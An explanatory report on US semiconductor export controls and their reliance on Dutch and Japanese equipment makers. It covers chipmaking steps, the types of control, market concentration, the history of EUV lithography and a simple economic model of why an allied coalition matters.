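# Semiconductor export controls and their dependence on allied suppliers

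## How chips are made and what an export control restricts

An export control forbids sending listed goods, software, know-how or services abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to keep advanced chipmaking out of China, restricting exports of both advanced chips and the machines used to make them. American companies build only some of those machines. Others, above all the lithography machines that print circuit patterns with light, come from the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments write their own export rules. An American control on chipmaking therefore works only if those governments cooperate or if American law can apply to companies in their countries.

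### One wafer through a fab

A chip starts as a wafer, a polished disc of silicon that a supplier slices from a single large crystal. Most modern fabs (chip factories) use wafers 300 mm across. Robots carry the wafers from machine to machine. One speck of dust can ruin a chip, so the air in the fab is about 10,000 times cleaner than the air outside, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. The machines build the circuit in layers, with the transistors (the switches that do the computing) at the bottom and the wiring above them. Each layer takes roughly the same steps.

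Making each layer of a chip begins with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film over the whole wafer. The film may be a conductor, an insulator or a semiconductor, depending on what the layer is for.

The clean wafer then goes into a coater/developer, which applies a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist, or resist, spins the wafer very fast to spread it, and bakes the coating. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, uses a Tokyo Electron machine as the standard example of a coater/developer.

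Next comes lithography. The machine shines ultraviolet light through a reticle, a glass plate that carries the pattern for that layer. Lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it on the resist, and the light changes the resist chemically wherever it lands. The machine prints one small area, shifts the wafer, and prints again until the disc is full. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns: Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, gives a range from 365 nm for simple chips down to 13.5 nm for the smallest details. Two kinds of machine come up constantly in arguments about export controls:

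- EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use the 13.5 nm light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has blocked their sale to China since 2019.
- Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines shine 193 nm light through a film of water. They are the most advanced kind that China can still buy.

Fabs that have both EUV and DUV use EUV for the layers with the smallest features and still print the rest with DUV.

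Back in the coater/developer, a liquid washes away the resist that the light has softened, and the remaining resist serves as a stencil. An etching machine then uses reactive gases or a chemical bath to cut into the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. A fab can also print and etch the same layer two or four times to make features finer than its lithography machine could print in one pass. Good etching and deposition machines are therefore very valuable to a fab that cannot buy EUV machines.

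For the layers that hold transistors, an ion implanter fires charged atoms into the silicon. Raw silicon conducts electricity only moderately well, and the added atoms determine where current will flow. Other machines strip off leftover resist, polish the surface flat, and wash away particles and traces of metal with ultrapure water and chemicals, as Accretech's *Illustrated Semiconductor Manufacturing Process* describes.

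Between steps, inspection machines look for defects and metrology machines measure whether lines and films have the right dimensions. According to KLA's *Chip Manufacturing 101* (KLA sells these machines), many defects are smaller than 10 nm, while a human hair is about 75,000 nm wide, and each chip takes more than a thousand process steps. With that many steps, a fab cannot skip the checking. If each of a thousand steps went right 99.9% of the time, only about 37% of the chips would work.

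The fab repeats these steps for each layer, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Getting from design to mass production can take four months. At the end, the fab tests the wafer, and a saw cuts it into chips for packaging. A fab that lacks any one essential kind of machine cannot finish a wafer. A government that wants to stop advanced production can therefore look for chokepoints, which are inputs that few suppliers make and that a buyer would need years to replace.

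### Why governments restrict chips, and why the machines too

The industry ranks chips by "node", a label in nanometres that roughly tracks how small their features are. Smaller features mean more transistors per chip and less power for the same computing. American rules define "advanced-node" differently for each type of chip, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 investigation by the US House Select Committee on the CCP. Logic chips, which include processors, qualify at 16/14 nm and below. NAND flash, which stores data, qualifies at 128 layers and above. DRAM, a computer's working memory, is subject to a set of density thresholds at roughly 18 nm.

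Much of the concern is about AI. More computing power lets a developer train better models and run more copies of them, and IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* points to military uses, including cyber warfare, as well as commercial ones. The House Select Committee reports that China's army has a doctrine of "intelligentized" warfare, which relies on heavy computing for sensing and decisions, and that it published close to 3,000 AI-related contract notices in 2023 and 2024. This is decent evidence that the army wants AI, but weaker evidence that any given fab's output ends up in a weapon. The Committee also acknowledges that weapon systems use plenty of older chips, which can be tougher and cheaper, so the military case for targeting advanced nodes seems to rest mostly on AI.

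A ban on chip sales alone would not stop China from making its own chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists three aims behind the October 2022 controls: to cut off China's access to high-end chips, to block the design tools and equipment it could use to make such chips itself, and to block the components it could use to build its own equipment.

A chipmaking machine produces chips for years, so blocking the sale of one denies the buyer far more than intercepting a smuggled chip does. But a sale made before a rule takes effect is very hard to undo, and Chinese buyers had time to stock up. They spent $38 billion on products and services from the five largest equipment makers in 2024 alone, according to the House Select Committee.

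Machines are easier to track than chips, though. ASML sold 418 lithography systems in 2024, while the House Select Committee cites an expectation that American companies would produce and deploy over 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. CSIS, which is generally sceptical of export controls, grants that they can work for equipment because the machines come in small lots and are heavy and hard to transport, install and maintain, whereas chips are small enough to hide. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reaches a similar view from an AI governance perspective. A handful of fabs produce virtually all high-end AI chips, so monitoring new production looks considerably easier than finding chips already sold. A fab also continues to depend on the machine maker's engineers and spare parts to keep its lines running.

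A chip's performance is fixed when it leaves the fab, so an export rule can set a performance limit. Machines are harder to regulate this way because many can make both permitted and forbidden chips. For example, some older ASML immersion DUV models suit a 28 nm fab but can also help a fab reach 7 nm. For machines like these, regulators often end up asking who the buyer is and what the buyer will make.

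### Licences and the kinds of control

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular exporter to send particular items to a particular recipient. Most controls require a licence rather than banning sales outright, so their effect depends on the licensing policy. Under a "presumption of denial", the government nearly always refuses. Under a lenient policy, a restricted company can keep buying. For example, the United States put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on its Entity List in December 2020 with a permissive policy, and continued to grant licences for equipment.

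In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes export control rules and issues licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), its authority covers exports, reexports (onward shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, and it can change its rules without first asking for public comment. In the Netherlands, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs is responsible for licensing, and a customs office handles applications. In Japan, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issues licences.

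All three countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than forty states that agrees on common control lists. It works by consensus and Russia is a member, which limits the scope for new controls. The three governments have therefore added national rules, which do not fully match. In December 2026 the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the MATCH Act, which would press allies to close the gaps, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) had earlier reported a senator's suggestion that Congress might not get to the act until 2027.

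A list-based control applies to specified items. If every buyer in a country needs a licence, it is a countrywide control. The United States has countrywide controls for China on more than three dozen types of equipment and components used only for advanced chip production. These controls are the easiest to enforce because nobody has to determine what the buyer plans to do with the item. However, a company can try to avoid them by designing a machine that falls just outside the technical definition.

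An end-user control applies to specific recipients. The main American one is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled goods only under a licence from BIS. It can cover ordinary equipment, but only for the organisations listed, and a listed company can buy through a firm that BIS has not listed yet. In September 2025 BIS tried to limit this with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any firm at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. BIS suspended the rule that November, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

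An end-use control restricts exports based on what the recipient does. BIS requires a licence for exports to any fab in China that makes advanced-node chips, whether or not the company is on the Entity List. In October 2025 this mattered for the memory maker CXMT, which the House Select Committee named as the major advanced producer missing from the list. The exporter has to find out what the fab makes. BIS also applies end-use controls to chips. A November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The same rule adds a list-based licence requirement for such chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

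A service control restricts work such as installing a machine, repairing it, or advising the people who run it. Americans need a licence to support Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, even if the work is on machines the fab bought years ago. This makes the control one of the few ways to affect equipment already in China. The House Select Committee found that no ally had comparable restrictions on providing services, or selling any equipment, to the listed companies.

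These kinds of control overlap, and a machine can be subject to one but not another. Under the American rules in force in October 2025, the countrywide control did not cover older immersion DUV models, but an exporter needed a licence to send one to an advanced logic fab. A 28 nm fab could buy the same model, but if it then passed the machine on to the advanced fab, that would be diversion, the delivery of a controlled item to a forbidden buyer through a permitted one. For machines built outside the United States, BIS determines whether American law applies largely through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

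### The companies

The equipment makers outside China:

- ASML (Netherlands) makes lithography machines and is the only maker of EUV.
- Tokyo Electron (Japan) makes coater/developers, and also etching, deposition and cleaning machines.
- Nikon (Japan) competes with ASML in lithography, mostly for older kinds of chip.
- Applied Materials (United States) has one of the widest ranges, covering most steps except lithography and resist coating.
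- Lam Research (United States) makes etching, deposition and cleaning machines.
- KLA (United States) makes inspection and metrology machines.

On the Chinese side:

- SMIC is the largest contract chipmaker and the most advanced producer of logic chips.
- Huawei designs chips and telecoms equipment, and by the House Select Committee's account also directs a partly hidden network of fabs and equipment firms.
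- CXMT makes DRAM and ranks fourth in the world, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026).
- YMTC is the largest Chinese maker of NAND flash.
- Naura makes etching and deposition machines, among others.
- SMEE makes lithography machines.

### Dates

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | The Export Control Reform Act becomes law | BIS |
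| 2019 | The Dutch government blocks EUV sales to China at American urging | IAPS |
| December 2020 | The United States puts SMIC on the Entity List | House Select Committee on the CCP |
| October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | CSIS |
| December 2022 | The United States puts YMTC on the Entity List | House Select Committee on the CCP |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands bring in equipment controls; BIS tightens its own in October | CSIS |
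| December 2024 | BIS extends its rules to more foreign-made equipment, with Japan and the Netherlands exempt | House Select Committee on the CCP |
| September–November 2025 | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule, then suspends it | BIS |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries | Morrison Foerster |
| December 2026 | The House's final defence bill includes the MATCH Act | The Business Times |

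## Which countries make the machines, and where American firms lag

Worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment came to $136.2 billion in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. ASML had the largest share, at $27.5 billion, or about a fifth, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. ASML is Dutch, Tokyo Electron is Japanese, and the other three are American. Chinese firms supplied only 3.2 percent of the world's equipment by value in 2023, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

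On these totals the United States looks well placed, but its position varies a lot from one kind of machine to the next.

### Shares by type of machine

Research firms sell data on market share by machine type, and little of it is free. In *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025*, Castellano (2026) reports that Lam, KLA and ASML gained share in the markets they serve, while Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron lost it. Castellano also shows that market share depends heavily on how the market is defined. In 2022 Applied Materials announced that it had over half the market for electron-beam systems used in process control, but KLA still dominated inspection and metrology as a whole because most of that market is optical.

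The free market-share figures for coater/developers conflict. *The Machine Behind AI*, an online book, gives Tokyo Electron 91 percent of the market, while Envisioning's *Semiconductor Coating and Development Equipment* gives Tokyo Electron and its Japanese rival Screen a combined 88 percent. The two figures cannot both be right for the same market in the same year, and neither comes from a primary source. Either way, Japan's share seems to be about 90 percent. For deposition and inspection, MarketPublishers' *Global Semiconductor Processing Equipment Market Growth 2025-2031* names the leading firms.

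| Machine type | Leading firms and home countries | Market shares | American position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | ASML 100% | Absent |
| Other lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan) | ASML well ahead | No maker of advanced machines |
| Resist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron, Screen (Japan) | Tokyo Electron 91% (The Machine Behind AI), or both firms 88% (Envisioning) | Almost absent |
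| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam (US); Tokyo Electron, ULVAC (Japan); ASM International (Netherlands) | Split among several firms | Strong |
| Etching | Lam, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron, Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) | Lam first | Strong |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials, Axcelis (US) | American firms hold most | Strong |
| Inspection and metrology | KLA, Applied Materials (US); Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec (Japan); ASML (Netherlands) | KLA well ahead | Strong, with a gap in EUV masks |
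| Cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron (Japan); Lam (US) | Japanese firms hold most | Present but behind |
| Mask writing | NuFlare, JEOL (Japan); IMS Nanofabrication (Austria) | These firms hold most of the advanced market | Weak |

Mask writers draw the circuit pattern onto the mask, or reticle, usually with electron beams. A fab that buys finished masks from a specialist doesn't need its own mask writer, but its supplier does. The American company Intel bought IMS, which makes mask writers, in the 2010s. This gives the United States a corporate link to the market but little manufacturing.

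American firms also have gaps in the categories they lead. KLA dominates inspection, but Japan's Lasertec has a near-monopoly on inspecting the masks that EUV machines use, according to The Machine Behind AI. A U.S. rule on inspection equipment would therefore need Japan's help to cover the advanced end of the category.

Companies also build many of their machines outside their home countries. CSIS found that the three big American toolmakers' equipment sales to China were 1.1 times all American exports of such equipment to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. By then, roughly two thirds of what these firms sold to China must have shipped from other countries. KLA has factories in Israel and Singapore as well as California, and Lam's largest manufacturing site is in Malaysia. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way around controls that applied only to goods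 exported from the United States.

### A concentration index, worked through

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. EUV lithography machines have a single supplier, so their market scores 100² = 10,000. A market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

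If Tokyo Electron has 91 percent of the coater/developer market, its share alone adds 91² = 8,281 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares. The other 9 percent can add at most 81, so the index is between 8,281 and 8,362. Envisioning gives Tokyo Electron and Screen a combined 88 percent, and the index then depends on how they divide it. An even split gives 44² + 44² = 3,872, while a very lopsided one gives nearly 88² = 7,744, plus a little for the remaining firms. The two sources therefore allow an index anywhere from about 3,900 to 8,400, and the market is highly concentrated throughout that range.

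To illustrate with round numbers, suppose Lam has 45 percent of the market for etching machines, Tokyo Electron 30, Applied Materials 15, and small firms the remaining 10. The index is then 2,025 + 900 + 225 = 3,150, plus at most 100 for the small firms.

Antitrust agencies calculate the index by firm because firms set prices. For export controls, it makes more sense to add up the shares of each country's firms first, because governments issue the licences. Coater/developers then score at least 7,744 using either source's figures, because both leading firms are Japanese, and the disagreement over Tokyo Electron's exact share matters little. In the etching example, the United States has 60 percent and Japan 30, which gives 3,600 + 900 = 4,500.

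The market share of suppliers outside a proposed coalition is probably even more useful. In the hypothetical etching market, an American control would leave suppliers with 40 percent of the market free to sell. Adding Japan would cut this to 10 percent. For coater/developers, an American control without Japan would leave nearly the whole market uncontrolled.

### A test for a true chokepoint

Concentration is a snapshot. A market can have one dominant supplier because nobody else can build the machine, or because nobody else has needed to. Only the first is a chokepoint. Four questions help to tell them apart:

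- How many firms make a machine that is good enough, and how many governments would have to agree to stop them?
- How many years would the buyer need to build its own, and then to get it working in a fab?
- How much of the work depends on tacit skill, the kind that engineers learn by doing and nobody has fully written down?
- Do the makers themselves depend on suppliers that are just as hard to replace?

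Some evidence suggests that China's progress in chipmaking equipment depends more on how hard the machines are to make than on whether they are controlled. CSIS points out that China came to dominate the equipment for making solar cells, which resembles simpler chipmaking equipment, and that the Chinese firm Naura makes both. The United States never controlled solar equipment, so the comparison can't show what a control would have done. But CSIS argues that the bigger difference between the two industries is that chipmaking machines are far more complex. If that's right, controls on machines that are easy to copy won't delay China for long.

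EUV lithography passes on all four questions. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines. According to IAPS, commercialising the technology took €6 billion and 17 years of research and development. Those 17 years are only a rough guide to how long China would need. China could be faster because it knows that the machine can work and can hire people who have built one. CSIS cites a report in the Dutch newspaper NRC that an employee who stole equipment secrets moved to China and now works for Huawei. But China could also be slower, because ASML could buy mirrors and lasers from the best firms in the world, while a Chinese developer has to replace those firms too. China's 2015 industrial roadmap called for domestic EUV machines before 2030.

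Even if a firm built a working prototype, chipmakers would still have to qualify the tool, meaning show that it runs reliably enough for production. The Machine Behind AI estimates that this takes two to four years at a leading-edge fab.

Tacit skill is hard to measure, but ASML's *Annual Report 2025* describes a case in which it was lost. The company still supports the PAS 5500, a lithography machine introduced in the early 1990s. As experienced engineers retired, ASML lost knowledge of the machine and has had to recover documentation and reverse-engineer its own product. An outsider trying to reverse-engineer a far more complex machine, without access to the original suppliers, would presumably find this much harder.

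Physics also limits how far a fab can go without EUV. The smallest structure that a lithography machine can print in one exposure (its critical dimension, or CD) follows the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ reflects the quality of the process. With k₁ at 0.3, an immersion DUV machine with a 193 nm wavelength and an NA of 1.35 prints structures of about 43 nm. A standard EUV machine, with a 13.5 nm wavelength and an NA of 0.33, prints structures of about 12 nm. ASML's newest EUV machines raise the NA to 0.55 and print structures of about 7 nm. A DUV fab can get below 43 nm by exposing a layer more than once, but this requires extra masks and process steps and adds chances for a defect.

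The case is weaker for immersion DUV machines, because both ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan make them, so two governments have to agree. The machines are still hard to copy. China's roadmap called for a domestic immersion machine before 2025, but IAPS describes Chinese chipmakers as still relying on stockpiled imports for complex steps such as lithography. Very few firms supply the optics and lasers.

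The large stock of existing machines is a bigger problem. ASML reports that about 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use. Owners sell machines they no longer need, and ASML refurbishes and upgrades older models. Chinese fabs already own many immersion machines. Stopping new immersion sales would limit growth in China's capacity, but the fabs could keep using the machines they have for as long as they could maintain them.

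No single country controls the supply of etching machines as a broad category. The American firms Lam and Applied Materials, the Japanese firms Tokyo Electron and Hitachi High-Tech, and the Chinese firms AMEC and Naura all sell them. For ordinary etching steps, a Chinese fab therefore has alternatives to American machines, even if they are worse.

An export control on etching machines probably has to name specific capabilities. NAND memory, for example, needs extremely deep, narrow holes through a tall stack of films, and very few machines can etch them well. The control probably also has to cover engineers, because etching depends on tacit skill as well as hardware. The toolmaker and the fab work out the mix of gases, pressure, power and timing for each step together.

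Countries that supply components for these machines may also matter. The Machine Behind AI puts the Swiss company VAT Group's share of the market for the semiconductor industry's vacuum valves at 75 percent, and every etching, deposition and implantation machine requires such valves. If Chinese toolmakers depend on VAT's valves too, Switzerland could have more influence over Chinese etchers than any country that makes etchers. That would depend on how hard the valves are to copy, which a high market share doesn't show.

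### How the United States lost lithography

American companies once led in lithography. In the 1970s most chipmakers used projection machines from Perkin-Elmer, a Connecticut optics company, which printed a whole wafer in one scan. In 1978 GCA, a Massachusetts firm, introduced the first commercially successful stepper. Steppers allowed finer patterns by printing one small area of the wafer at a time, as today's machines do, and they soon became the standard.

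Nikon introduced a stepper in 1980, and Canon followed. By the middle of the decade Nikon had overtaken GCA. The Japanese firms worked closely with strong domestic customers in the booming memory business. Nikon also made its own lenses, while GCA bought lenses from Zeiss in Germany and had trouble with their consistency. GCA's customers complained about unreliable machines and poor service, and many left when the chip market slumped in 1985.

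American rescue efforts came late. General Signal, an industrial conglomerate, bought GCA in 1988. Sematech, a chip industry consortium partly funded by the US government, paid to improve GCA's machines. The later models were technically good, but chipmakers had already built their production lines around Nikon's machines and didn't want to switch. General Signal closed GCA in 1993. Perkin-Elmer had sold its lithography division in 1990 to Silicon Valley Group (SVG), a California equipment maker.

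GCA's failure matters for the chokepoint test because it shows that a new supplier must build a good machine, persuade fabs to requalify their processes for it, and have enough revenue to survive while they decide. A Chinese lithography firm with guaranteed state funding and customers who cannot buy from ASML would find the last two easier than GCA did.

EUV gave the United States another chance. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium called EUV LLC, which covered most of the cost of a research project at the Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories. The government supplied the laboratories and decades of earlier research on optics and X-rays. By 2001 the partners had a full-size test machine in California. According to the Department of Energy's *Basic to Breakthrough* (2026), Berkeley researchers pioneered EUV techniques from the late 1990s,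 began a partnership with Sematech in 2001, and tested the technology for over 20 years with light from a particle accelerator. The department is praising its own laboratories, but there is little doubt that they were important.

The consortium still needed a company that could turn the research into a product. Nikon and Canon were the obvious candidates, but after the trade disputes of the 1980s American officials did not want to hand the technology to Japan. SVG was American but small. ASML, a Dutch company, joined in 1999 after committing to do research and buy components in the United States. Two years later it bought SVG, the last American maker of advanced lithography machines. The US government reviewed the sale and allowed it on condition that ASML sell Tinsley, SVG's specialist mirror business.

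EUV then took far longer than planned, mainly because the light source was too weak. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and helped fund its research. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the San Diego company developing the source, to speed up the work. The Department of Energy dates commercial EUV to 2019, more than two decades after the consortium began.

The United States lost the product but kept a large part of the science. The decisions looked reasonable at the time because Intel wanted a working machine, the Netherlands was an ally, and few people in 2001 were thinking about lithography as a way to hold back China. It's also far from clear that SVG could have done what ASML did, and under an American owner the technology might never have reached production.

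### American and German parts in a Dutch machine

To make EUV light, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a vacuum chamber. A powerful laser hits about 50,000 droplets a second and turns each one into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine has to keep it in a vacuum and steer it with mirrors. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of it, so after ten reflections less than 3 percent (0.7¹⁰) is left. That's why the power of the source limits how many wafers the machine can print.

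Three countries make the critical parts. The United States mainly contributes the light source, which Cymer still develops and builds in San Diego for both EUV and DUV machines. ASML also makes major modules in Wilton, Connecticut, at a site that passed from Perkin-Elmer to SVG and then to ASML, and it has software and metrology teams in Silicon Valley. ASML owns Cymer, so Cymer cannot act as an independent American company and refuse to supply it. Any leverage lies with the US government, which can regulate exports from San Diego and may be able to claim jurisdiction over machines containing American parts.

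Germany supplies the laser and the optics. Trumpf, a family-owned engineering company, makes the laser that hits the tin. Carl Zeiss SMT makes the mirrors, as well as the lenses for ASML's DUV machines. Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of optical modules, according to a longform.social post quoting ASML's annual report. In the report, as quoted there, ASML says it could not meaningfully carry on its business if Zeiss failed to maintain or expand its capacity. ASML owns 24.9 percent of Zeiss and bought €4.4 billion of goods and services from it in 2025, up from €3.9 billion in 2024.

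ASML's purchases from the German firm Zeiss equal more than a quarter of its 2025 cost of sales. The highlights of ASML's *2025 Annual Report* list sales of €32.7 billion and a gross margin of 52.8 percent, which implies a cost of sales of about €15.4 billion. Germany could in principle stop EUV production about as effectively as the Netherlands, where the finished machines ship from.

Of ASML's 5,100 suppliers, a few others are also close to irreplaceable. The Machine Behind AI estimates that Gudeng Precision in Taiwan makes over 80 percent of the pods that protect EUV masks in transit. China also has leverage over ASML, whose machines contain magnets made with rare earths. In 2025 China introduced export controls on some of these materials. ASML had begun preparing in early 2024 and reported no material effect on its customers. China then suspended the restrictions for a year as part of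 a trade deal with the United States. A coalition that targets ASML's Chinese customers has to expect China to look for chokepoints too.

### New American attempts at lithography

By late 2026 several American start-ups were trying to get back into the field. None had a machine that a fab could buy.

xLight, a California company chaired by the former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger, has the most government support. It wants to replace the tin-droplet source with a free-electron laser, in which a particle accelerator sends electrons through a row of magnets that make them give off light. xLight (2026) plans to put the laser outside the fab and feed up to 16 lithography machines from it. The company says that this would deliver much more power to each machine, so a fab could make more chips with the lithography machines it already has. Sharing one source also means that a breakdown could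 stop all 16, so a fab would probably want a spare.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department offered xLight $150 million in incentives in return for equity of the same value, and NIST (2026), the department's standards agency, announced the final award in June. The money is for a prototype at the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York. NIST had earlier said that xLight planned to start using the prototype in 2028, connected to existing EUV machines. The company had also raised $40 million in July 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive (2025), and was in talks by June 2026 to raise another $350 million, according to *xLight EUV bet* (Dina 2026). If the new round closes, those sums will total $540 million, compared with the €4.7 billion that ASML spent on research and development in 2025 alone.

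Even if xLight's laser succeeded completely, the company would still depend on ASML, because the laser replaces only the light source. A fab would still need ASML's scanner and Zeiss's mirrors. Dina reports that the laser could reach wavelengths as short as 2 nm, but today's EUV mirrors work only in a narrow band around 13.5 nm, so shorter wavelengths would require new optics and resists. *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that xLight was seeking an agreement with ASML. But in September, *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, 2026) reported that ASML was keeping laser-produced plasma and working towards 1,000-watt sources.

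Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, wants to replace the whole lithography machine with one that uses X-rays from a particle accelerator, and eventually to make chips itself. It has raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion from investors including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and In-Q-Tel, which backs technology for national security, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. The company says its prototype has printed contacts 12 nm across and connecting holes 30 nm apart, as Bits&Chips' *US startup Substrate raises 100m to take on ASML and TSMC* reports. It hopes to cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from an estimated $100,000 to under $10,000 by the end of the decade.

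Industry experts told TechInsights that Substrate "definitely" had something, but its test patterns mainly demonstrate resolution. A production machine also has to align each layer with the ones below, keep defects rare, and run fast day after day. ASML's current standard EUV machine prints 220 wafers an hour. heise's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* noted that Substrate had disclosed few technical details and no concrete timeline. Researchers at MIT were working on X-ray lithography in the early 1970s, so the field is familiar with how long it can take to get from a good image to a useful machine.

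Inversion Semiconductor, also in San Francisco, is at an earlier stage. It plans to fire a high-power laser into gas to accelerate electrons, which would produce light with a wavelength closer to that of X-rays. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026), puts its early funding at $500,000, plus a $750,000 government award shared with Lawrence Berkeley. The laser alone is about 30 metres long, and the company says even a test lithography machine is several years away.

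## Why a ban by one supplier country fails

American firms are strong enough in etching, deposition and inspection that the United States could disrupt Chinese fabs alone. Sustaining the disruption is harder, because companies in other countries can make the sales that an American ban forbids. This is called backfilling, and it is the main reason the United States needs its allies.

### How backfilling works

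If the United States stops Lam and Applied Materials from selling etching machines to China, Chinese chipmakers will still want the machines and have the money to buy them. Tokyo Electron already makes etchers, so it can fill some of the orders straight away.

A rival to American firms would first have to develop its own version of a machine that only they make well, which would normally be a poor investment. Gregory Allen and Emily Benson write in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023) that Dutch and Japanese companies increasingly stayed out of the categories that American firms dominate, because entering them would have cost billions or even tens of billions of dollars and brought in little. A ban makes entry more attractive by removing the strongest competitors from a very large market.

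The American firms lose revenue that would have helped fund their next machines. The rival improves its product by filling Chinese orders and can later sell it in South Korea or the United States. By then the United States has also lost leverage, because China no longer needs the American machine.

Foreign toolmakers also have a reason to design their machines without American parts, which can make the machines subject to American law. The Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* (2023) argues that no country could make chips or equipment without any American technology in the near term, which in this industry means only a few years.

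The allies' incentives make the problem worse. In an invented example with two allies, each gives up profits worth 3 if it stops selling to China. If only one stops, the other gains extra sales worth 2. The ban works only if both stop, and each government values a working ban at 4, so if both stop, each ends up with 4 − 3 = 1. But each ally does better by continuing to sell, whatever the other does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if the other stops, and 0 instead of −3 if the other keeps selling. So both keep selling and get 0, when they could have had 1.

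The result depends on how much the allies care about the ban's purpose. If each valued a working ban at 6, it would get 3 by joining alongside the other, more than the 2 it would get by holding out. Each government would then join as long as it trusted the other to do the same. An American negotiator therefore has to persuade allies that advanced Chinese chips threaten them too, and that nobody else will cheat.

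### A simple model of why the last ally matters most

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, give a formula for how much a buyer suffers when a group of suppliers stops selling. If those suppliers held a share s of the buyer's spending on some kind of input, the buyer's cost for that input rises by the factor

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the buyer can switch between suppliers' products. It must be greater than 1, and a high value means the products are nearly interchangeable.

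The formula comes from a standard price index. If P is the overall price the buyer faces, P^(1−σ) is a sum with one term for each supplier. Each term's fraction of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending, so removing suppliers with a combined share s leaves (1 − s) of the sum. Raising (1 − s) to the power 1/(1 − σ) converts it to a ratio of prices, which is the factor above.

| Share of spending the ban covers | Cost factor, σ = 2 | Cost factor, σ = 3 | Cost factor, σ = 6 |
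|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

Clayton and colleagues use 6 as their benchmark for goods in general. The value for chipmaking machines is probably lower, since a fab has to requalify its process whenever it changes supplier.

In the hypothetical etching market of the previous section, American firms had 60 percent, Japanese firms 30, and small firms the remaining 10. With σ = 3, an American ban alone would multiply the buyer's costs by 1.6. Adding Japan would double this to 3.2. If a third government then stopped nine-tenths of the remaining sales, the factor would reach 10. That government controls only 9 percent of the market, but its ban would raise the buyer's costs by more than the American and Japanese bans combined. Whichever country joins last adds the most. The last holdout therefore has a strong bargaining position,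 because it could gain many customers by refusing and its agreement would add so much to the ban.

The model makes some assumptions that fit chipmaking equipment badly:

- The buyer is too small to affect prices. China is the world's largest equipment market, so if all its orders went to a few remaining suppliers, they would run short of capacity and charge more. The true cost would then be higher than the formula gives.
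- The buyer has had time to rearrange its purchases, but no new supplier has entered. A rival that develops a replacement machine would bring the cost back down.
- The buyer can make up for a worse product by using more of it. A fab often can't do this with a machine that is not precise enough.

The formula also gives a cost, whereas policymakers usually want to know how many years a ban would delay China. It is more useful for comparing coalitions than for predicting what any of them would achieve.

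Chinese toolmakers count as remaining suppliers too. They provided 9.6 percent of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023 by CSIS's figures, or 15 percent by an estimate from the research firm Bernstein. If every foreign supplier stopped selling, the cost factor with σ = 3 would be 3.2 at the lower figure and 2.6 at the higher one. But nearly all of those Chinese sales were of equipment for making older kinds of chip, so an industry-wide average understates the effect a full coalition could have on advanced fabs.

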